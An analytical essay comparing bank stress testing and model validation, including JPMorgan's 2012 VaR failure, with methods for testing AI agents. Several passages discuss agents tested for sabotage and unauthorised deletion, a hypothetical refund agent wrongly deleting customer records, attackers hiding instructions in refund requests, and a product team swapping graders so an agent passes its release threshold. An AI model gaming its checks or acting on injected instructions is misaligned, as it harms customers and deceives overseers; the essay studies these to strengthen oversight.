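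The Fed approved the final rules on 29 September 2026, with six governors in favour and Barr against, according to its official voting record (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bao Yilong reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the rules are close to the proposal. The Fed will take comments each year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

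It is too early to tell whether banks will respond by gaming the test. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the June 2026 test produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since a reform in 2020. Barr had called the proposed scenario one of the milder ones, so the result may reflect an easier test, stronger banks or both. Banks also had less reason to game this test, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already voted to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027.

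The order of events may matter more than secrecy. Before the reform, the Fed usually released its scenarios in February and applied them to the positions banks had held at the end of December. This timing kept banks from adjusting to the scenarios, but it would not have kept them from adjusting to published models, because a bank that knows the models can change its positions all year.

Publishing tests in advance is riskier for agents than for banks. To game a stress test, a bank has to buy or sell something, which costs money and leaves a record, whereas a developer can train an agent on published scenarios cheaply or by accident. The categories of harm and the scoring rules seem safe to publish if the scenarios stay private until the developer has frozen the agent.

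### How testers write scenarios for agents

To write a scenario for an agent, a person used to build the whole imitation workplace by hand, including its emails, files and tools. Since 2025, AI models have done much of this work. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short instruction about what to investigate. One model simulates the users and the results of the agent's tool calls, and another scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behaviour. The first release included 111 instructions. A second version in January 2026 added 70 more and included measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

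Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, such as sabotage, and writes a new set of scenarios each time it runs. The Fed similarly rewrites its stress-test scenarios every year, but Bloom is much faster and cheaper. A retailer could enter "deletes records that nobody asked it to delete" and have hundreds of imitation shops for testing its agent by the afternoon.

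Slow reviews leave tests and models out of date. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) reports that banks' reviews of AI models often took a year or longer, during which the model stayed locked and its data aged. Fraudsters who target payments between individuals can change tactics within days.

Generated scenarios have a version of Barr's monoculture problem, though. If one model writes every scenario, the set may repeat that model's ideas about how agents go wrong, with only the company names changed. If the agent runs on the same model, it may have the same blind spots. Testers can reduce these risks by using several models from different developers and by asking people who do the job to write some of the instructions. A refund clerk is more likely than a language model to know that two customers with the same name and address are often a parent and an adult child.

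### Severity and coverage

Severity is fairly simple to define for a housing scenario, because a 30% fall in prices is worse than an 11% fall, but agent scenarios have no such scale. A scenario might be severe because the agent could do a lot of damage or because the circumstances pressure it to do damage, and a tester should record the two separately. Damage depends on reach and reversibility, as in Nagaraj and Lee's ranking. Pressure is harder to judge by reading the scenario, but testers could estimate it by running several existing agents through the scenario and counting how many cause harm. They would need to repeat the count as agents improve, or the estimate would become outdated, as OFHEO's parameters did.

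Software testers can measure coverage when they can list the conditions that matter. Suppose the retailer lists ten, each present or absent, such as duplicate accounts, shared addresses and permission to delete. These have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations, but six well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every combination of any two conditions, and twelve are enough for any three. The refund agent's worst mistake needed three conditions: duplicate-looking accounts, a shared address and the delete permission. The twelve scenarios would have included that combination at least once, but the six might not have. Testers would still need to run each scenario many times.

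This method covers only the conditions on the list. To estimate how much the list has missed, testers can use a method from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. The chance that the next harmful run will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of harmful runs. If testers have seen 60 harmful runs and nine kinds of harm appeared only once, the chance is about 9/60, or 15%, so they should keep looking. The estimate applies only to scenarios from the same source, which makes a low figure less reassuring. If a generator never produces scenarios with shared addresses, the estimate cannot reflect them.

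Nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios for an AI agent in advance. The Fed's scenarios set paths for a few dozen economic variables, and a bank's positions stay roughly the same while the scenario plays out. But an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so it partly creates the situation it then has to handle. The same agent also works for thousands of companies with different tools and data, and people who learn how it behaves will try things no tester considered.

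Bad outcomes are easier to list than the situations that lead to them. British banks must run reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's failure and work back to what could cause it. The retailer could start from an empty customer database, a payment of $1 million to one person, or one customer's details sent to another. For each, it would identify the permissions and steps that make the outcome possible, then remove a permission or write a scenario around those steps. This would have led it to the refund agent's delete permission even if nobody had thought of duplicate accounts.

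### A proposal to regulate AI risk across the industry

Each scenario so far concerns one agent at one company, but failures can spread. Barr notes that even the Fed's test does not model contagion between banks, and relies on cautious assumptions to make up for this. Banking regulators call measures against risks to the whole system "macro-prudential". *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar measures for the AI that developers use inside their own companies, where the most capable versions usually appear first.

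The first part is a reporting system. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would send reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator, which would pass them to groups of specialists with prepared plans. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two companies, the coordinator could see the connection when neither company could.

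The second part sets safety requirements from three measures, much as banks hold more capital against riskier assets. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems, respectively. A second measure counts the hours experts spend attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. The third, an "alignment robustness score", measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. A poor combination of results would lead to measures such as tighter network isolation, fewer tools or a compulsory independent audit.

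Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent outsiders through the public interface would therefore count as 200. A company could get the same credit from 400 hours of testing by its own staff with full access, if their independence counted as 0.5. Reporting the weighted figure would at least discourage companies from advertising many hours of shallow testing. Mehta wants a working version to also discount repeated attempts at the same weakness.

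The first measure's relative scale is a problem. If a rival releases an agent with twice the autonomy, every other agent's A falls by half and its score falls too, although the agent can still delete the same records. Mehta considers this re-anchoring suitable for supervising a whole industry. It might help a coordinator decide where to look first, but requirements for a particular agent should depend on the damage that agent can do. The robustness score also comes from a standing set of tests, which would need regular replacement to avoid OFHEO's mistake.

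Mehta considers gaming of the measures the most structurally important way the system could fail, and borrows a remedy from banking. Banks that calculate risk with their own models will have to count at least 72.5% of the risk given by the regulator's standard method. A developer would have to publish its own estimate of compute-at-risk beside one from standard tables, so that outsiders could see any large gap.

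The proposal is untested, and Mehta acknowledges the risk of applying bank-style ratios to AI without the conditions that make them useful. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but there are no accounts for what an AI system can do. Markets do not continuously reprice a developer's risk, and capabilities can change within weeks. AI also has no lender of last resort. After the OFHEO test failed, the Treasury was able to keep mortgages flowing by putting $187.5 billion into the two companies, but no government has a comparable way to reverse the spread of a misaligned system.

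## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the model its reviewers approved

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, changed a risk model too easily, unlike OFHEO, whose stress test failed partly because it was so hard to change. The JPMorgan unit that used the model was over its risk limit at the time. An independent review group approved the new model, the unit's reported risk fell by half, and the unit went on to lose more than $6 billion.

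Most of what the public knows about the review comes from two reports published in 2013, one by a management task force at the bank in January and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence, noting that it had called its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, consistent with Dimon's own conclusions. The bank conceded in a footnote to its *Form 8-K* (JPMorgan Chase, 2013) that regulators and others might see the facts differently. But the Senate investigators, after reading the bank's emails and interviewing its staff, gave much the same account of the model as the task force.

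### The portfolio and its limit

The loss arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that JPMorgan had not lent out. Its traders in London ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses on its loans. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Managers had asked the traders to reduce the capital the portfolio tied up. Selling would have meant accepting losses, so the traders bought more contracts they hoped would offset the old ones.

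In mid-January 2012, the CIO's 95% VaR was over its limit for four days in a row (Metrick, 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*). The CIO was large enough to help push the whole bank over its own VaR limit of $125 million. According to the Senate report, Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Executives were also told that a new model, expected by the end of the month, would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%.

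The new model took effect on 30 January, and the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Managers had set the CIO's ordinary limit of $95 million under the old model. Because the new model halved the measured risk, traders could stay within that limit while holding positions that the old model would have put at $190 million. Even if the new model had been accurate, somebody should have decided whether the bank wanted to allow that much more risk.

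### The review, step by step

A mathematician in the London office built the new model. He had never developed a VaR model before, got less support than he asked for, and reported to a trader who oversaw the portfolio. The CIO had begun work on the model in 2011, before the breach made it urgent, partly to meet new capital rules. The traders also thought the old model overstated their risk.

The modeller submitted his work in November to the Model Review Group, which was separate from the CIO. The group asked for only a limited backtest, which compared the model's VaR with profits and losses on some trading days in a two-month period. The modeller said the CIO lacked the position data for a longer test, and the reviewers accepted this.

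The reviewers also did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and would therefore be more accurate. This was the worst decision in the review. A validator who sees VaR fall by half should find out which positions account for the fall and why, and can do so without knowing which model is right.

The reviewers noticed that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff had to complete by hand. The task force, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, called this process of "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another" error-prone. Some of the contracts also traded so rarely that their recorded price stayed the same for days. The model treated an unchanged price as a sign of low risk, although it often meant only that nobody had traded. Staff tried to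 estimate the missing price moves from similar contracts that traded more often, but did so inconsistently.

On 23 January, a week after the breach began, the trader told the modeller by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The task force found some evidence that the group sped up its review as a result and may have become more willing to overlook flaws it had already seen.

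The group approved the model a week later, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation. This was a conditional approval, in which reviewers let the bank use a model on the understanding that its owner will fix certain problems. Such approvals can be reasonable, and SR 11-7 allowed them if the bank added other controls. But the action plan called for automation at the same time as approval, and the group had no reason to think this was possible. Neither the group nor the CIO's risk staff checked whether it had happened. The bank dropped the old model on the day it approved the new one, though it could have kept the old VaR as the binding limit until the CIO finished the work.

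### The sum and the average

The best-known error was in a single formula. The model needed to know how sharply certain rates moved from day to day, including hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default in a given period. The modeller meant to divide each day's change by the average of the old and new rates:

relative change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2).

The spreadsheet divided the change in a hazard rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every relative change came out half as large as it should have. Working one line by hand would have revealed the error. For example, if a hazard rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula gave 0.2/2.1, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8%.

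The evidence doesn't establish that the formula error explains why the VaR fell by half. The task force thought the error probably halved the measured volatility, but could not say how much this had lowered the VaR. It was unsure whether the error affected every contract or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The two models also differed in other ways.

The reviewers might have caught an error that large without a longer backtest. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses exceed a half-sized 95% VaR on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 40 trading days, roughly two months, that would be about eight exceptions instead of two. If the reviewers had used all 40 days and rejected any model with five or more exceptions, they would have had about a 93% chance of catching a half-sized VaR and about a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate one. This assumes the error was already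 in the spreadsheet when they ran the test.

Backtesting also assumes that the profit figures are right. In July 2012 JPMorgan lowered its reported first-quarter results by $660 million because the traders had valued their positions too favourably. A backtest during that quarter would have compared a faulty VaR with understated losses. Reviewers who get their outcome data from the people under review need to check the data as well as the model.

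### When the faults came out

| Fault | When the bank found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Short backtest | Before approval | Reviewers accepted it |
| Manual spreadsheets | Before approval | An action plan that nobody checked |
| Unchanged prices for rarely traded contracts | Before approval | Inconsistent corrections |
| Use of pricing software the reviewers had not approved | Spring 2012, in a second review | The bank stopped using the model |
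| Division by the sum | After the bank had decided to drop the model | The bank disclosed it in the task force's report |

The bank reviewed the model again only after heavy losses. Newspapers had written about the "London Whale", a trader whose positions were big enough to move the market. On 10 April, the first trading day after those reports, the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the VaR that the new model had produced at the end of January.

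Three days later JPMorgan reported that the CIO's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Hardy har VAR*. In April the bank had not disclosed that it changed the model in January. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure* recounts that the bank later told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) it had no duty to do so, because it had reversed the change before filing its quarterly report. That may be a correct reading of disclosure law, but investors had seen a reassuring number without learning that the bank had just changed how it calculated it.

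James Kwak, a law professor whom Business Insider cites, pointed out that a bank has an immediate reason to look for spreadsheet errors that overstate risk, but errors that understate it bother nobody until the losses arrive. This helps explain the delay. At JPMorgan, the low figure also ended an awkward breach of a risk limit.

### Penalties and changes

In September 2013 US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million, and a US derivatives regulator fined it another $100 million the following month. The bank admitted wrongdoing in its settlement with the SEC. US prosecutors charged two former CIO employees with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017.

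JPMorgan Chase replaced the CIO's senior managers, took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved, and cut Dimon's pay from $23 million for 2011 to $11.5 million for 2012. The board's risk committee gained a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer, and was to receive more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to serious breaches of risk limits. Internal audit was to add people with risk expertise and examine the risk function more regularly.

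Replacing the model took longer, and by April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth VaR model for these positions since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. The bank said the latest change had an insignificant effect on average VaR, a kind of comparison its reviewers had skipped the first time.

### Expertise, independence and standing

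Effective challenge requires all three of these. The Model Review Group had enough expertise to recognise a fragile spreadsheet and to know that a longer backtest was desirable. Its mistake about sophistication was an error of judgement, since a complicated model has more places where errors can go unnoticed. The CIO had less expertise. The trade magazine CFO, drawing on the task force's findings, reported that the modeller was new to VaR and that the unit's chief risk officer was still learning the role.

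The reviewers were formally independent, since they did not work for the Chief Investment Office (CIO) and had no positions to protect. But they depended on the modeller for data, and he reported to a trader who wanted the model approved. According to the CFO, some risk managers within the CIO also did not feel independent enough to challenge the unit. An examiner who looked only at the review group's reporting line would have missed both problems.

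Standing was the weakest of the three. The group could refuse approval in principle, though nobody knows what would have happened if it had. But it hurried when the traders pressed it, and once it had approved the model, it had no leverage to make the CIO automate it. A reviewer with enough standing could have suspended the model in February and left the traders to explain the delay to Dimon.

The review shows that reviewers can't be judged only by whether they find faults. This group found the spreadsheet problem and wrote it down, which would have looked like evidence of a working review to anyone auditing the paperwork.

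### Was the process sound?

The bank's defenders can argue that JPMorgan had a good process and failed to follow it. It had an independent review group, a practice of backtesting and written conditions for approval. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said the "approval and implementation of the new VaR model was poorly done", according to International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*. Dimon called the episode an exception. The bank also maintained in its review that practices in 2012 had neither fallen below the standard required of directors nor caused the losses, Gandel reported.

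VaR as a method may also deserve less blame than it got. Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan’s Trading Debacle*, published days after the bank disclosed the loss, raised the possibility that a conventional VaR model should have caught the position. The old model's results from January support this, since they showed the CIO over its limit.

A stronger objection to blaming the review is that other warnings did not stop the traders either. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. The CIO exceeded a limit on sensitivity to credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in April. In late February, another measure put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss, and a CIO risk manager dismissed the numbers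 as "garbage". Managers who ignored these warnings might also have ignored an accurate VaR, or kept raising its limit.

Still, VaR was the measure the bank published and the one that had reached Dimon, so a continuing breach would have been harder to ignore than the others. The claim that the process was sound also fits poorly with the changes that followed. The process let reviewers attach conditions without anyone checking them, so it was missing a step even if everyone involved had been diligent. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides filed with the SEC, acknowledged that scrutiny of the CIO had not kept up with the growing complexity of its activities. The bank seems to have had the right controls but not to have made the traders' permission to trade depend on them.

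### The same pressures before an agent's release

An AI developer close to a release date could easily end up in JPMorgan's position. Suppose it will release an agent only if the agent deletes data without authorisation in at most 0.5% of test runs. The automated grader flags 40 of 5,000 runs, or 0.8%. The product team proposes a new grader that it says will stop counting harmless deletions of temporary files. The new grader flags 20 of the same 5,000 runs, or 0.4%, and the agent passes.

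The team may be right about the old grader, just as JPMorgan's traders might have been right about the old VaR model. The developer can find out by having somebody outside the team read the 20 runs on which the graders disagree, which takes less than three and a half hours at ten minutes each. If 15 of them are harmful, and the 20 that both graders flagged are harmful too, the true rate is at least 35 in 5,000, or 0.7%, and the agent fails. The old result should stand until somebody has done this reading.

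The 0.5% limit should also be reviewed if the new grader proves accurate. Whoever chose it was used to a grader that flagged twice as many runs, so keeping it would allow about twice as much real harm. If the developer publishes the new score, it should publish the old one beside it, with the date and reason for the change.

Open findings are harder to avoid, because no review of an agent will be complete and a developer that waited for every fix would never release anything. The approval therefore needs to account for late fixes. Suppose reviewers find that the agent's logs do not record every deletion. They could approve the agent without permission to delete and add that permission once the logging works, or they could grant it for 30 days and have the software withdraw it automatically unless a reviewer renews it. Both options give the product team a reason to fix the logging without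 anyone having to remember to check.

JPMorgan's reviewers were told that the data for a longer backtest did not exist, and they accepted a short one instead. An AI agent's reviewers may likewise be told that there is no time to build a realistic copy of a customer's system for testing. They should then record that test as not done and limit the agent to uses that do not depend on it.

None of this works if the reviewers can only advise. The harm from a delay is visible every day before a release, while the harm from a missed fault appears later and may fall on somebody else. Reviewers who can only write findings will therefore face pressure to soften them. The developer could require a reviewer's signature for release and let only a named executive outside the product team override a refusal, in writing and with a copy to the board. Executives would sometimes override the reviewers, sometimes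 rightly. But the product team would first have to persuade an executive to sign the decision, which is harder than hurrying a reviewer.

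## An attempt to validate a portfolio agent by bank methods

JPMorgan's reviewers could have found the spreadsheet error by working one line by hand. An agent built on a language model has no line of calculation to check this way, so a validator needs another way to see how it gets from information to action. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) splits each decision into stages and proposes a separate test for each. Dixon, who writes for the consultancy Quiota, tried the method on an agent that helps manage a small investment portfolio. The paper builds on the older SR 11-7 and appeared in June, two months after US regulators excluded agents from their guidance.

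### Acting on a hidden state

Dixon uses the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions made with incomplete information. The agent can't see the true state of the world, but it receives observations that give clues to it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It then takes an action and gets a reward that depends on the action and the true state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present one, not on earlier ones.

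In symbols, S is the state, O the observation, A the action and R(S, A) the reward. The belief b(s) is the probability that the state is s, given everything the agent has observed. T(s, s′) is the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′, and Z(o, s′) is the chance of observing o if the new state is s′. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b_new(s′) = Z(o, s′) × Σ T(s, s′) b_old(s) / N.

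The sum is over all the old states s, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent's goal is to choose actions that maximize expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent finds two accounts with the same name and address and is 90% sure that they are duplicates. It then sees that both accounts placed orders in the same minute from different phones. If that happens with 5% of duplicates and 60% of pairs that belong to two people, the new belief is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 43%. (T drops out because the accounts don't change while the agent looks at them.)

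Suppose that removing a duplicate saves $1 and deleting a real customer costs $200. Deletion is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 200/201, or about 99.5%, sure that the record is a duplicate. An agent that wrongly deletes a record may have been 99.9% sure on poor evidence, or it may have been only 90% sure and deleted the record anyway. Both errors add one to a count of wrong deletions, but the first agent needs to read evidence better and the second needs a stricter rule for acting on it.

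Dixon puts so much weight on testing beliefs because of a theorem showing that an agent can choose the best action from its current belief alone, without any other information about the past. The theorem applies to exact probabilities, but a language model's stated probabilities may be inexact and may not drive its actions.

### How a good return can hide a wrong belief

Suppose an investment agent estimates an 80% chance of a financial crisis each month for a year, and therefore buys a lot of gold. A crisis occurs in only one of the twelve months, but gold rises 30% because central banks are buying it. The agent earns an excellent return, so a validator who looked only at returns would approve it.

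A test of its beliefs would not. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between each state's probability and its outcome (1 for the state that occurred, 0 for the others), then averages these sums over time. Lower scores are better. This agent scores 1.28 in each calm month and 0.08 in the crisis month, for an average of 1.18. An agent that gave each state a 50% probability every month would have scored 0.5.

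Dixon proposes other tests for the later stages. Forecasts should correlate with what happens next, the agent's actions should earn more than a simple benchmark, and somebody should check that the objective is the one the organisation wants. The six kinds of model risk follow from the same division into stages.

| Kind of risk | What is wrong | How it might affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
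| State-space | The list of possible states omits something important | It has no state for two people with the same name at one address |
| Filtering | The agent draws the wrong belief from its evidence | It ignores the different phones |
| Forecast | The belief is right but the prediction based on it is wrong | It expects staff to be able to restore any deleted record |
| Policy | The agent chooses a poor action given its beliefs and forecasts | It deletes a record when only 90% sure |
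| Utility-specification | The objective differs from what the owner wants | It aims for an empty queue and gives no weight to intact records |
| Parameter | Somebody chose a setting badly | The threshold for deletion is 95% instead of 99.5% |

State-space risk does the most damage, because the error carries into every later stage and better calibration can't remove it. Dixon also writes total risk as the sum of the first five errors. Nobody could calculate that sum, since one error is in probabilities, another in returns and another in portfolio weights, but the five errors make a reasonable checklist.

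### The portfolio and its results

The data ran from 10 June 2024 to 12 June 2026 and covered seven large US companies, including Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan, as well as a gold fund and a long-term government bond fund. Each month, an OpenAI model received its previous belief and a summary of returns, volatility, commodity prices and credit conditions. It returned probabilities for five states of the economy that Dixon had chosen in advance.

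Ordinary software then turned the probabilities into return forecasts, blended them with returns implied by the market, and picked the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and risk. It could not bet on falling prices or put more than 35% in one asset. The language model did not choose trades or tools, so this "agent" is closer to a forecaster in a fixed pipeline than to the refund agent.

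| Strategy | Annual growth | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 15.9% | 10.9% | 1.68 | 7.8% | 0.142 |
| Variant ("POMDP Utility") | 18.2% | 12.3% | 1.50 | 10.1% | 0.132 |
| Equal weights | 23.1% | 17.5% | 1.26 | 11.8% | 0.113 |
| Risk parity | 23.1% | 17.5% | 1.26 | 11.8% | 0.113 |
| 60% shares, 40% bonds | 11.5% | 13.8% | 0.95 | 10.7% | 0.064 |
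| Maximum past Sharpe ratio | 10.1% | 15.1% | 0.87 | 13.9% | 0.052 |

The equal-weight portfolio earned the most, turning $1 into $1.34, while the agent turned it into $1.23 but did best after adjusting for risk. The last column is consistent with the average annual return minus 3.5 times its variance, where 3.5 is the risk aversion Dixon set for the agent.

To test the beliefs, Dixon needed to know which state the economy had been in. Nobody can observe that, so Dixon gave each of the 18 months a label based on the returns that followed.

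| State | Average belief | Months with this label | Share of months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Boom | 7.4% | 5 | 27.8% | 0.001 |
| Soft Landing | 7.5% | 4 | 22.2% | 0.018 |
| Inflation Shock | 16.5% | 3 | 16.7% | 0.98 |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0 | 0% | 0.09 |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 6 | 33.3% | 0.07 |

The p-values come from a coverage test like the one banks use to check whether VaR exceptions are too frequent. It compares the number of months the beliefs implied with the number that occurred. The beliefs implied 9.9 months of Crisis and 6 occurred, a gap that chance could explain in so short a record. The test rejected the beliefs about AI Boom and Soft Landing. Dixon's approximation is poor when the implied count is as low as 1.3, but an exact binomial calculation still gives probabilities of about 0.8% and 4%.

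Dixon describes the calibration for Inflation Shock as almost perfect, but the test compares only averages, so a program that gave the state a 16.5% probability every month would also have passed. Dixon's Brier scores for the five states add up to 0.96. A program that ignored the data and gave every state a 20% probability would have scored 0.80. Lower scores are better, so measured against these labels, the language model's probabilities were less accurate than that uniform guess.

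The labels may even have made the model look better than it was. A third of the months were labeled Crisis, even though an equal-weight portfolio grew by 23% a year over the period and never fell more than 12%.

The portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio was therefore based on poor beliefs, much like the imaginary gold buyer's. Excessive fear of a crisis may have made the portfolio cautious, which would explain its low volatility and small falls even if the agent had no insight into the economy. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, deliberately produced a similar effect with a single instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or fearful markets, which cut an agent's largest fall by 9.4 percentage points.

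Dixon also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what they contributed. Historical returns alone gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.43, and adding market signals raised it to 1.60. With economic data fed in directly, the ratio fell to 1.46, while adding the language model's beliefs to the market signals raised it to 1.68. Dixon concludes that economic data help most when the model uses them to infer the state. But the version with beliefs and the full system have identical results, so the comparison can't show what the economic data added to the beliefs.

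A more useful ablation would have replaced the beliefs with a constant, such as 55% for Crisis every month. If the Sharpe ratio had stayed near 1.68, the language model's monthly judgement would have contributed nothing.

The Sharpe ratio stayed between 1.58 and 1.75 across different settings for risk aversion, reliance on history and reliance on the beliefs. Three of the alternatives did better than Dixon's own settings, which suggests that Dixon had not simply picked the best-performing ones. But every version ran on the same months, so this stability doesn't show that the result would hold in other months.

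### What one small study can support

Over 18 months, a Sharpe ratio of 1.68 has a standard error of about 0.9. The 0.08 that the beliefs appear to contribute is therefore far too small to distinguish from luck, and the same is probably true of the agent's lead of 0.42 over equal weights.

Larger experiments give more reason for doubt. Wang ran six models 91 times on three periods of the US stock market. No run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and Dixon reports only one set of results.

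The language model may also have remembered part of the test period. Dixon does not name the OpenAI model or say when its training data ended. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna, without being given any data, could correctly say whether a stock had risen or fallen over a given 20 days of 2022 about 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after their training data ended. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) suggests testing such agents on future data instead of past data, which rules out memory but takes years.

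An independent reviewer would also have questioned the results table. It shows risk parity matching equal weights to four decimal places, but risk parity gives less money to riskier assets, so the two should differ when one asset is Nvidia and another is a bond fund. Dixon reports 18 monthly decisions, but two years of data should allow only about 12, because each decision required a year of history. The agent's Sharpe ratio and volatility imply a final value of about $1.28 per dollar, but the table gives $1.23. These may be small slips, but Dixon built the agent, tested it and judged the results, and effective challenge is meant to prevent one person from doing all three.

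Dixon also defines a correlation test for the forecasts but never reports the result, which leaves the forecasting stage without a reported test of its own. Dixon acknowledges much of this, describing the belief tests as exploratory and the portfolio as a proof of concept.

The study's one example is enough to show that a validator can record an agent's beliefs separately from its results, and that doing so may expose a fault that isn't visible in the results. The study can't show that the agent is good or that its beliefs improved its decisions.

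### An agent's risk as a credit loss

Nagaraj and Lee avoid the question of what an agent believes. They start with the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt lost in a default and by the amount owed. A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults has an expected loss of $800.

For an agent, the corresponding factors are the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. Severity includes only harm that nobody can undo. Reach includes permissions the agent seldom uses, because an attacker may use them.

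This example uses Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative settings for a customer-service agent that takes 12 steps per session, and a made-up loss of $1,000. Somebody attacks the agent in 3% of sessions, for example by hiding instructions in a refund request.

| | Normal session (97%) | Attack (3%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% | |
| Chance over 12 steps | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
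| Unrecovered loss | $150 | $750 | $168 |
| Reach | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Expected harm | $7 | $1,702 | $58 |

Multiplying the three averages gives about $13, less than a quarter of the correct $58. The result is too low because an attack makes all three factors worse at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's more detailed simulation, the same multiplication gave $838, while the correct figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. A tester should therefore measure normal sessions and attacks separately and combine the results only at the end.

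The formula has an advantage over Dixon's method because it works even if nobody can say what the agent believes. It also shows which control would help most. If the retailer could recover 85% of the loss during attacks too, expected harm would fall from $58 to about $17. But the formula doesn't explain why an agent fails. Its inputs are also much harder to estimate than those for loans, since banks have records of many defaults, and an attacker will try to make an agent's past failure rates irrelevant. Nagaraj and Lee call this estimation the central unsolved problem.

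### An inventory in the form of a graph

Both methods apply to one agent at a time. *Recursive Governance*, which Nagaraj also co-wrote, replaces the bank's list of models with a graph that software keeps up to date. Each agent is a node, with arrows to the agents that use its output or call on it. If an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

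In a simulation of 17 agents, the failure of one that executed trades blocked six others and left ten running. Since the simulation contained no real agents, this confirms only that the software follows the connections in its graph. The rule is still useful because a bank with hundreds of connected agents could not trace the effects of a failure by hand. But it works only if the graph is complete, and agents can make undeclared connections during a task.

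Agents with no arrow between them can also fail together if they run on the same language model. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 256 agents and calculated the buffer each would need to cover losses at the 99% level. The buffer was $153 if the agents failed independently and $782 if they shared a model. The graph should therefore include the underlying models as nodes.

The tools enter through a risk score:

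score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for an irreversible action, up to a total of 20. The refund agent's owner might rate its impact at 2 because refunds are small. Its autonomy is 5, and its three tools, which read customer data, make payments and delete records, add up to 10.5. The agent's score is then 0.6 × (2 × 5) + 0.4 × 10.5, or 10.2, which is in the lowest tier because it is below 15.2. Agents in that tier need only a check on the overall distribution of their outputs before use.

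Taking away the delete permission would lower the score by only 2. The cap on tools is meant to keep a harmless indexing program with 60 read-only tools out of the higher tiers, but it also means tools alone can never move an agent out of the lowest tier. For the refund agent, one irreversible tool should have been enough to require a fuller test.

### Separating the agent's contribution from automation

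Banks may also use agents as validators, which could make frequent reviews affordable. In November, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) pointed out in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that comparing an agent's work with manual work gives the agent too much credit. To use an agent, a bank first has to digitise its records and write automated tests, and those would find many faults without any agent.

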